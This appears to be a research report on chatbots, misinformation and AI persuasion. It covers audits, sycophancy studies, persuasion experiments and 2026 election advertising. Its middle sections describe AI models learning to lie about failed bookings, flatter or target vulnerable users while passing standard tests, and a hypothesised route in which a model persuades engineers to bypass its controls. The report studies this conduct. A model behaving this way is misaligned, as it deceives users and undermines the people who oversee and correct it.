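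In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots, all with web access, on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked a neutral question and a leading question about each story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including one from Meta AI that repeated a false story and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

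The chatbots also did better than traditional search engines, even though the search engines were graded leniently. A search engine passed if its first page had even one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood, and the user would still have had to choose that link. AI summaries did worse than search engines, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

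An older and gloomier figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining responses were correct, the share of correct responses rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that the chatbots did answer, the error rate rose from

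*18 / (100 − 31) ≈ 26%*

to 35%. The chatbots had become much more willing to answer and somewhat less reliable when they did, which is not quite what the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026.

Unplanned political slant is harder to measure because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Before the British elections of May 2026, the analytics firm Peec gave popular chatbots 5,000 prompts about political issues. The chatbots mentioned Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, more than any other party leader, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), which suggests that this visibility may have contributed to his party's success. The count is weak evidence for that, because a mention can be critical and a chatbot that searches the news will mention whoever dominates it.

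Developers have good reason to fix an unintended error once someone reports it. After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, but the next false story may cause the same problem.

### Why one audit finds 5% and another 70%

The questions used in an audit affect its results at least as much as the chatbot being tested. NewsGuard's regular audits use neutral questions, leading questions that assume a false claim is true, and malicious questions designed to bypass a model's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025).

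*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) shows that the wording of a question affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, such as a supposed journalist's demand for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Only two links in the study came from the Pravda network.

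The overall rate is an average weighted by the share of each kind of question:

*rate = s₁ × 11% + s₂ × 18% + s₃ × 24%*

If neutral, biased and malicious questions are given equal weight, the figure is about 18%, which is what the institute reported. If 90% of real questions were neutral, 8% biased and 2% malicious, the figure for the same chatbots would be about 12%. Only the AI companies could say what the real shares are, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

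| Test | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi) | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | False claim repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, both broad and narrow | False claim supported | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war | Russian state-linked source cited | 18% |
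| Demos, July 2026 (Nilsson-Julien) | 50 lurid claims from a sanctioned group | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading questions about 15 false stories | Story not fully debunked | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even with a warning | About 70% |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because the tests counted different things and used different models. Language and timing also matter. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-language audit in which chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting unanswered questions as failures. NewsGuard (2025) recorded a 40% failure rate by the same measure in June 2025, when false claims about breaking news were spreading faster than reliable reports.

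### From slanted answers to changed views

Audits measure what chatbots tell people, but few studies track what people believe afterward. The most relevant evidence is the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which an assistant secretly promoted social media to people who were already discussing it. This shifted their views much more than the secret campaign on basic income did.

A slanted answer to a voter's own question is more like the conversation about social media, because the voter has chosen the subject. But those participants were paid to talk, whereas someone who wants a quick fact may read two sentences and leave. The experiment also tested favourable comments rather than invented events, so it does not show how many people would believe a planted story.

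The number of people affected also depends on who causes the slant. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 10% of them use chatbots for news, and one in 50 of those users asks about a particular minister. That makes 20,000 people. A planted rumour that surfaces in 5% of the answers reaches 1,000 of them, while the owner of a chatbot that they all use could slant every answer. Ordinary errors might reach just as many people, but some would make the minister look better and others worse, so their effects could partly cancel out.

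Waight and colleagues worry most that chatbots hide the source of what they repeat. A reader of a Chinese state newspaper can take its ownership into account, but someone who gets the same wording from an American chatbot has much less reason to suspect state influence. State media have begun to exploit this. NewsGuard has documented Russian and Chinese outlets quoting chatbots' answers to support their own claims.

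## Manipulation that no user asked for

A chatbot can also mislead people when neither its developer nor an outsider wants it to. It may flatter users or play on their fears because similar replies scored well during training.

This threat model starts with a training process that rewards the wrong thing, rather than with an actor. The chatbot must be able to work out from a conversation what a particular person will respond to. It already has access to the user, who opened the chat. The user might come to believe something false or get used to leaving decisions to the chatbot, and the harm is whatever goes worse as a result. The developer can prevent this by catching the manipulative behavior before release, and the manipulation also fails if users ignore the chatbot's flattery.

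*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes several ways a language model could come to manipulate people. It could imitate manipulation in its training text, since novels contain a lot of it. It could also learn to manipulate from human feedback, or use manipulation as a means to some other goal. Most experiments so far concern learning from human feedback.

### How a thumbs-up can reward a lie

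OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. A user's rating doesn't show whether the answer helped them or only pleased them.

Suppose a travel assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails. If the assistant admits this, the annoyed user clicks thumbs-down. In a few practice conversations it happens to reply that the flight is booked, and the user, who can't see the error, clicks thumbs-up. Training makes that lie more likely, so it earns more approval in the next round. The assistant can end up lying routinely without any plan to deceive people.

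In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small Llama model, using other models to play the users. Within a few rounds of training, the booking assistant was lying about failed bookings. A model that answered political questions learned to agree strongly with whatever view it inferred the user held, however extreme. A model in a therapist's role encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

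The therapist model learned to do this selectively. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A made-up calculation shows why. Suppose flattery earns a thumbs-up from 90% of easily led users and candour from 40%, while among other users flattery earns one from 30% and candour from 70%. A chatbot that is candid with everyone wins approval in

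*0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.4%*

of conversations, and one that flatters everyone in 31.2%. One that flatters only the easily led reaches

*0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4%*

The gain is only one percentage point, but training for approval favours it, and 98% of users would never notice anything wrong.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to prevent it in the therapist model, even when that data made up to three-quarters of the total. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models.

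No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback this way.

At least one commercial product has had a milder version of the problem. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

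Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model, so OpenAI launched it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. But the episode shows that a trial based on approval can miss sycophancy, since users may approve of the flattery.

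Data from another company show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or to lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects received more thumbs-up than the baseline.

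Users often invited this treatment. Many asked Claude to write their messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. In about 50 instances they then expressed regret, for example because the words did not sound like them. The percentages describe the effects a conversation could have had on someone, whether or not it had them, and users who rate conversations may not be typical. The share of rated conversations with such problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

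A model that learns only to please its own user will mostly confirm that user's political opinions rather than change them. The incentive is different when a campaign trains a model on what wins votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write statements for election candidates, using real biographies. Twenty simulated voters chose between two versions of each statement, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In some runs, they also trained the models to predict the voters' comments.

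After training, the models won between 52% and 55% of contests against their original versions. The share of statements that GPT-4o flagged as disinformation rose from 5–6% to 6–7%, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but those figures come from different models. Disinformation rose by 26% for Llama, the model with the 4.9-point gain.

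El and Zou ran the same experiment with social media posts, where the reward represented engagement. Both models became more popular, but disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's. Training for an audience's approval can therefore increase falsehood, but does not always. Real people judged only the study's sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's version 56% of the time.

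### Trying to persuade and succeeding

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. By this definition, a chatbot that urges someone to join a terrorist group has attempted persuasion even if the person is repelled. Researchers can't ethically test whether real people would fall for such appeals, and a failure with one person is weak evidence of how others would respond.

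Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation covers 600 claims in six categories:

- harmless facts
- harmless opinions
- controversial subjects
- conspiracy theories
- claims that favour undermining human control of AI
- "non-controversially harmful" claims, which advocate acts such as torture or human trafficking

One model plays a user who largely rejects a claim, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether each reply attempts persuasion. On a sample of messages, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 84% of the time. It could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so weak and strong attempts count equally.

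GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 non-controversially harmful claims, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered helping with a crime better than recommending one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a February 2026 update by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion at rates near zero, while Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time with its reasoning set to low and about 25% with it set to high.

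All these models had instructions to persuade, so the results show how readily a model helps someone misuse it. Chang and colleagues removed those instructions in their experiment. They tested the small Qwen model trained on harmless arguments, described earlier, and a version trained on stereotypically evil replies. The table gives the share of first replies that argued for the claim.

| Kind of claim | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on evil replies |
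|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Non-controversially harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The last column is less surprising than the rise after harmless training, because a model trained to sound like a villain might well argue like one. That model's attempts to argue for harmless facts also fell from 91% to 6%.

Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity without retraining it, had no consistent effect, even when the researchers steered the model towards evil or persuasion itself. Neither the original model nor any steered version made any attempts on the non-controversially harmful claims, but both kinds of retraining led to some.

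An unprompted attempt to persuade can be benign. The original model argued for 78% of the controversial claims, and one claim in the human-control category was that AI should be free of legal constraints, a view some people sincerely hold. The test also did not count arguments against a claim, so a model that vigorously debunked a conspiracy theory would score zero.

### Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people

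Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempted and successful manipulation in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for instance on whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third, the control group, then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinions in a particular direction.

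The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques in the explicit condition and told it not to deceive people in the non-explicit one. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, sometimes at the cost of a bonus. For example, they could sign a petition or give up money for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were all invented.

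In the table below, "changed sides" means that someone who initially opposed the assigned position crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Became firmer" means that someone who was neutral or already leaned towards that position moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
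| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
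| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini had more effect than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In finance, both had more effect than the cards on beliefs and investments, but not on requests for advice. In health, only the explicit version changed more minds than the cards, and the non-explicit version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. The health cards imitated reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less helpful on health.

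The results varied by country too. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, even though fewer of them became firmer in their beliefs. A developer that tests a model only on Americans could easily misjudge its effect elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a model to check Gemini's replies on policy for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit condition. The most common were appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt. Yet the two conditions changed beliefs and behaviour by nearly the same amount, so how often Gemini used these techniques was a poor guide to how much it influenced people, at least for Gemini on policy.

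Explicit instructions did work better on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count techniques in those conversations. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources were associated with more. These are correlations, so the techniques may not have caused the difference. For instance, Gemini might have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

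Google DeepMind, whose safety framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues question the finding on effectiveness, pointing out that on one measure the estimated odds of a changed belief were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimate was so uncertain that the test could hardly have settled the question either way.

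The non-explicit condition is not evidence of spontaneous manipulation, because the model still had a hidden goal. Simulated conversations in which Gemini only had to help someone decide are a better indication. A judging model found a manipulative technique in 1.9% of replies in those conversations, compared with 22.3% in ones with a hidden goal alone. The true rate may be below 1.9%, since false alarms could make up much of such a small total. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones.

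The study also does not show how much of the change came from manipulation. It had no condition in which Gemini argued openly and fairly for one side, so ordinary persuasion could explain much of Gemini's advantage over the cards.

### Persuasion as a route to power

A much stronger claim is that a capable model with its own aims could gain power by persuading people. Kowal and colleagues describe this as a commonly hypothesised way for humans to lose control of AI. The system would influence people to disable or bypass the mechanisms that limit it, and could then act with less supervision. Kowal and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, which treats the undermining of human control as a critical risk. Experts disagree about how likely it is.

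The argument starts from the claim that influence is useful for almost any goal. A model will probably fail at whatever it is trying to achieve if someone shuts it down or retrains it for a different purpose, so it would help to persuade an engineer to leave it running. This would be true even if the model did not value power for itself. It might need to persuade only one person with the right password, rather than an electorate.

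If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would work is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

If every such request needed approval from two people who judged it separately, the chance of success per attempt would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the chance over 100 attempts to about 1%. Both calculations probably overstate the chance of success, because they assume that nobody reports the failed attempts, and a single complaint could lead the company to investigate.

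The argument also depends on the model having a fairly stable aim that its developers did not intend. The feedback experiments offer only weak support for this. When Williams and colleagues let a manipulative model write out private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a habit that training reinforced would explain these results without any long-term plan.

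The model would then have to recognise that persuasion serves its aim, and persuade people over many conversations without being detected. Kowal and colleagues mention a model that slowly builds trust with a user, and one that advises on decisions while subtly sabotaging them. Their evaluation would miss both, because it tests whether a model obeys an explicit instruction. A low score is a good sign about safety training, but it can't rule out that a model behaves well when the request is obvious and still manipulates users when nobody has asked it to.

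Persuasion would also have to work on people with good reasons to resist. The experiments on political opinions and investments do not test this, since participants risk little by changing a survey answer. An engineer who breaks a security rule could lose their job. But the engineer may use the same assistant every day and have come to rely on its advice. Future models may also be more persuasive than the ones researchers have tested.

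### The missing campaign

Nobody has publicly traced a political campaign to a model's own aims. In the covert operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, people chose the targets and usually the message. If models were already pursuing political goals on their own, one might expect at least one clumsy attempt to have come to light by now.

The usual reply is that small, unplanned effects across a billion users would be hard to see. Suppose a popular model has a slight slant that moves 1 user in 1,000 from one side of an issue to the other. Among a billion users, that is a million people. To have a good chance of detecting the shift in an experiment on an evenly divided question, researchers would need roughly

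*n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.001² = 4 million*

people in each group. A large AI company might manage that, but independent researchers could not. Elections and news events would also move opinion far more than this at the same time. Sycophancy could be harder still to detect, because a model that agrees with everyone might push people further apart while leaving the average opinion where it was.

This reply makes the lack of a known case much less reassuring about accidental influence, although it isn't evidence that a shift has occurred. It is a weaker defense of the claim about power, because a model pursuing a political aim would have to push many users in the same direction or concentrate on a few important ones. Investigators who looked for either pattern could find it in the model's conversations.

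Examining the model's replies is easier than measuring the opinions of a billion people. A developer can ask a model the same question while posing as many different users, then compare the answers. But the therapist model that targeted 2% of its users looked normal in general tests. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

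## What reaches voters, and what it changes

A chatbot that moves people by 10 points in an experiment may hardly move an electorate, because most voters will never talk to it. Getting from the first figure to the second takes a multiplication:

*votes gained = N × r × a × s × d × (1 − o)*

Here *N* is the number of adults, *r* is the share of them that a campaign reaches, and *a* is the share of those people who pay attention. The shift *s* is the net share of attentive people who change their answer. Of that shift, *d* is the part that lasts until polling day and *o* is the part that opposing messages undo. Most persuasion experiments measure *s* and sometimes *d*. They provide little evidence about *r* and *a*, because the researchers pay people to take part.

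### From one conversation to an electorate

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and one version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (about 0.88%) had a conversation in which they typed at least two messages.

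In a separate survey experiment, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Agreement rose by about 13 percentage points immediately. About 5 points of that remained a month later, or 38%. Suppose a campaign showed the advertisement to half of America's roughly 260 million adults, the chatbot worked as well on them as in the experiment, and nobody argued the other side. The campaign would gain

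*260 million × 0.5 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000*

supporters, or about 1 adult in 4,600. At the prices in the test this would cost around $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford.

The table shows how much the total would grow if each term were perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Term | Value used | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% | 2 times as many supporters |
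| Attention | 0.88% | About 113 times |
| Immediate shift | 13 points | Just under 8 times |
| Share that lasts | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Opposing messages | None | No gain, since opposition can only reduce the total |

Attention matters far more than any other factor. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone who talked to it would win fewer than half a million supporters this way.

People's choice of candidate is harder to change than their views on tuition policy. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump models that Lin and colleagues tested produced a gap of only 3.1 points in the share choosing Harris. If each model accounted for half of that gap and a third of the effect lasted, the same advertising campaign would gain about 6,000 votes nationwide. An equally effective campaign for the other candidate could cancel most of that gain.

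Even these totals may be too high for a real campaign. A university ran the advertisements, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people respond more readily to universities than to other advertisers. They also found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than did the paid survey participants, whose opinions were the basis for the 13-point figure.

### What a persuaded voter costs

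Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with the videos that campaigns already use. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched something unrelated. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

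A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude did no better than the advertisements, and slightly worse on one of the two measures.

The researchers then estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and a video advertisement $100. The comparison depends heavily on one assumption. People in a survey have to watch the video, so its effect will be smaller when it interrupts something on YouTube. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners estimated how much of the effect would survive. Their median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which gives

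*$50 per 1,000 views / (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01) = $100*

With the median answer, the advertisement's cost falls to about $7, making it much cheaper than the chatbot. They had reason to be cautious, since real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. If only 14% of that effect survived too, the chatbot would cost roughly $340 to $530 per voter. That discount is probably too harsh, because someone typing replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end.

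The cheapest way to recruit people to talk to a chatbot is also the first to run out of people. The $48 figure assumes recruitment through Prolific, a paid survey site with about 110,000 active American users. If all of them talked to the chatbot, the experiment's persuasion rate would yield 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes even under the 1% assumption.

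Newer models have since overtaken the videos. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first, chatbots raised agreement with the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, they moved people by 13.6 points. The video figure for that issue, 5.9, is weaker evidence because a technical fault showed participants a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a result from the 2025 study to fit the new sample.

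The second experiment had no video. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and the average effects ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling models to rely on information gave no overall advantage, although it had in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

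Using 20.3 points in the earlier calculation raises the total from 57,000 to about 89,000, assuming the same share of the effect lasts, which this study did not test. If 2% of people replied to the advertisement instead of 0.88%, the original 57,000 would rise to about 130,000 with no improvement in the model.

### What voters saw in 2024

Before the many national elections of 2024, politicians and journalists warned of a flood of AI fakes. Calvet-Bademunt recounts that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. A few incidents became famous. The calls imitating President Biden's voice reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire, and Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, which she publicly corrected.

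Reviews during and after the year found little sign of a larger effect. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. It found no clear sign that results differed from what polls had predicted. In *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), Bruce Schneier said that deepfakes did not seem to have decided any election that he and Nathan Sanders, both of Harvard, knew of.

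Comparing election results with polls is a fairly crude test, because polls often miss by a couple of points and a one-point effect would not show up. The comparison would also miss a larger effect early in the campaign, since the polls would already include it. The reviews are therefore good evidence against a catastrophe but only weak evidence about small effects.

Motyl and Gurley point out in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that many of the year's most influential images and clips showed real events. They also cite a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. That figure measures suspicion as much as exposure, because some of those voters may have seen genuine pictures and others may have missed convincing fakes.

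### Fact-checks and advertisements in 2026

EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) covers 1,525 fact-checks that 35 European organisations published in September 2026. Of these, 235 (15%) dealt with content that someone had created or altered with AI. One viral fake image showed Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. Other fakes showed Ukrainians being dragged off to the army and a crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport. EDMO thinks people probably shared some of the material, including false videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet, to make money.

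The other 85% of the fact-checks did not involve AI, so people still make most known falsehoods in older ways, such as giving a real photograph a false caption. But these percentages are shares of articles and don't directly measure audiences. A fake seen by millions counts the same as one hardly anyone noticed. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and several organisations may check the same picture. AI content appeared in at least one, and possibly two, of the five false stories that EDMO listed as circulating most widely in Europe that month.

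In the United States, AI has moved into ordinary campaign advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a count that *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes to the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

Such a large ratio owes a lot to its tiny starting point. Researchers at Wesleyan University had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in 2024, as Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports. Their totals for 2026 grew quickly:

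| Counted by | Ads identified | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |

AI ads nevertheless made up a small part of what voters saw. Total spending on congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion in late May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), so the known AI share was about 1%. By 9 August the total was just under $3 billion, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Even the $80 million counted almost four weeks later would have been less than 3% of that total. Figures in the project's *2026 Elections* (2026) show that advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

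The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for synthetic images. According to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), this method misses some ads because it isn't always possible to tell whether an editor used AI. The spending figure, however, includes the full cost of promoting an ad, even if AI produced only a few seconds of it.

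That money also buys airtime, which costs the same whether or not a campaign used AI to make the ad. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Spending averaged about $620,000 on each of the 220 ads identified by October. As a hypothetical example, if AI saved $50,000 in production on each ad, the sponsor could buy about 8% more airtime. That advantage would be real but much smaller than the headline total suggests.

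### Open use and deception

Whether an ad discloses its use of AI is a separate question from whether it deceives anyone. More than 70% of the AI videos that the Wesleyan researchers had found by October carried no disclaimer. Some used AI only for a stock shot of a handshake, and a label would hardly make those ads more honest. A labelled ad can still mislead people, for instance if they remember what a candidate appeared to say and forget the label.

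The Texas Senate race had several kinds of AI-generated ads. Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran one in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. According to PolitiFact, an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, made a lifelike deepfake of Talarico saying that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes another deepfake the group paid for, which showed him in a dress singing a parody of "Favorite Things".

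Few viewers would take the song for a real performance. The speeches are more troubling because a voter could plausibly believe Talarico gave them. He said the people behind the Paxton ad were "lying about a candidate in this race". Both parties used AI in the Texas primaries, although Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the national spending the Wesleyan researchers had identified by October.

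These cases differ from the covert operations that AI companies have exposed, because voters can find out who is speaking. An opponent can answer, reporters can ask for an explanation, and the sponsor has a reputation to lose. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads may hurt the candidate they are meant to help. If they do, some of the $187 million may have lost votes for the candidates it supported, a risk that an anonymous account spreading the same video would not face.

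### The argument from demand

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known sceptical argument, but it predates most of this evidence. It argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because the supply of misinformation was never the main constraint.

Producing more falsehoods increases consumption only if people want falsehoods they cannot already find. But anyone who distrusts vaccines or hates a politician can already find plenty of free material to confirm it. Most people see very little of this material, while a small, active group consumes a great deal. That group stands out for its strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not for better access. Thousands of additional articles would therefore mostly go unread. The weak response to the French agency's fake news sites fits this prediction well.

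Simon and colleagues similarly doubt that better-quality fakes would change much. Photo-editing software could produce convincing fakes long before AI, yet many successful falsehoods are crude. A blurry clip may even seem more authentic than a polished one. The researchers think the content matters less than whether it supports a story that people already favour. Most people would not see the improved fakes anyway, because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets.

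AI can also help reliable journalists, so the sceptics conclude that it would have to boost the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained overall. Their reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose that of every 100 news items people read, 99 are reliable and one is misleading. If AI increases the reading of reliable items by 1%, that adds 0.99 items. The reading of misleading items would have to rise by 99% to add as many. If five items in 100 are misleading, it would have to rise by 19%.

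The calculation compares volumes correctly, but it relies on one true item making up for one false one. A hundred accurate reports about a candidate's tax plan will not help a voter who has gone to the polls on the wrong day. The argument is strongest for general political propaganda, where another false story changes little, and weaker for a specific falsehood that leads someone to act.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also largely set aside two possibilities. One was that chatbots would mislead people by mistake, which they did not expect to become a significant risk to society. The other was that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, which they called "entirely speculative" in 2023.

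### People who never went looking for it

Hendrix (2026) writes that millions of people now use chatbots to find out about elections. Someone who asks a chatbot where a candidate stands on rent control wants a true answer, so low demand for misinformation does not protect them if the answer is wrong. The answer also does not have to compete for attention with everything else in a social media feed, because the person has already opened the conversation.

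The secretly persuasive assistant that Velez and colleagues tested shifted an estimated 1 in 100 users, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If that estimate is right, an assistant with 26 million American users could shift 260,000 of them, more than four times as many people as the advertised chatbot. The assistant is far less persuasive in each exchange, but it could shift more people because it already has an audience.

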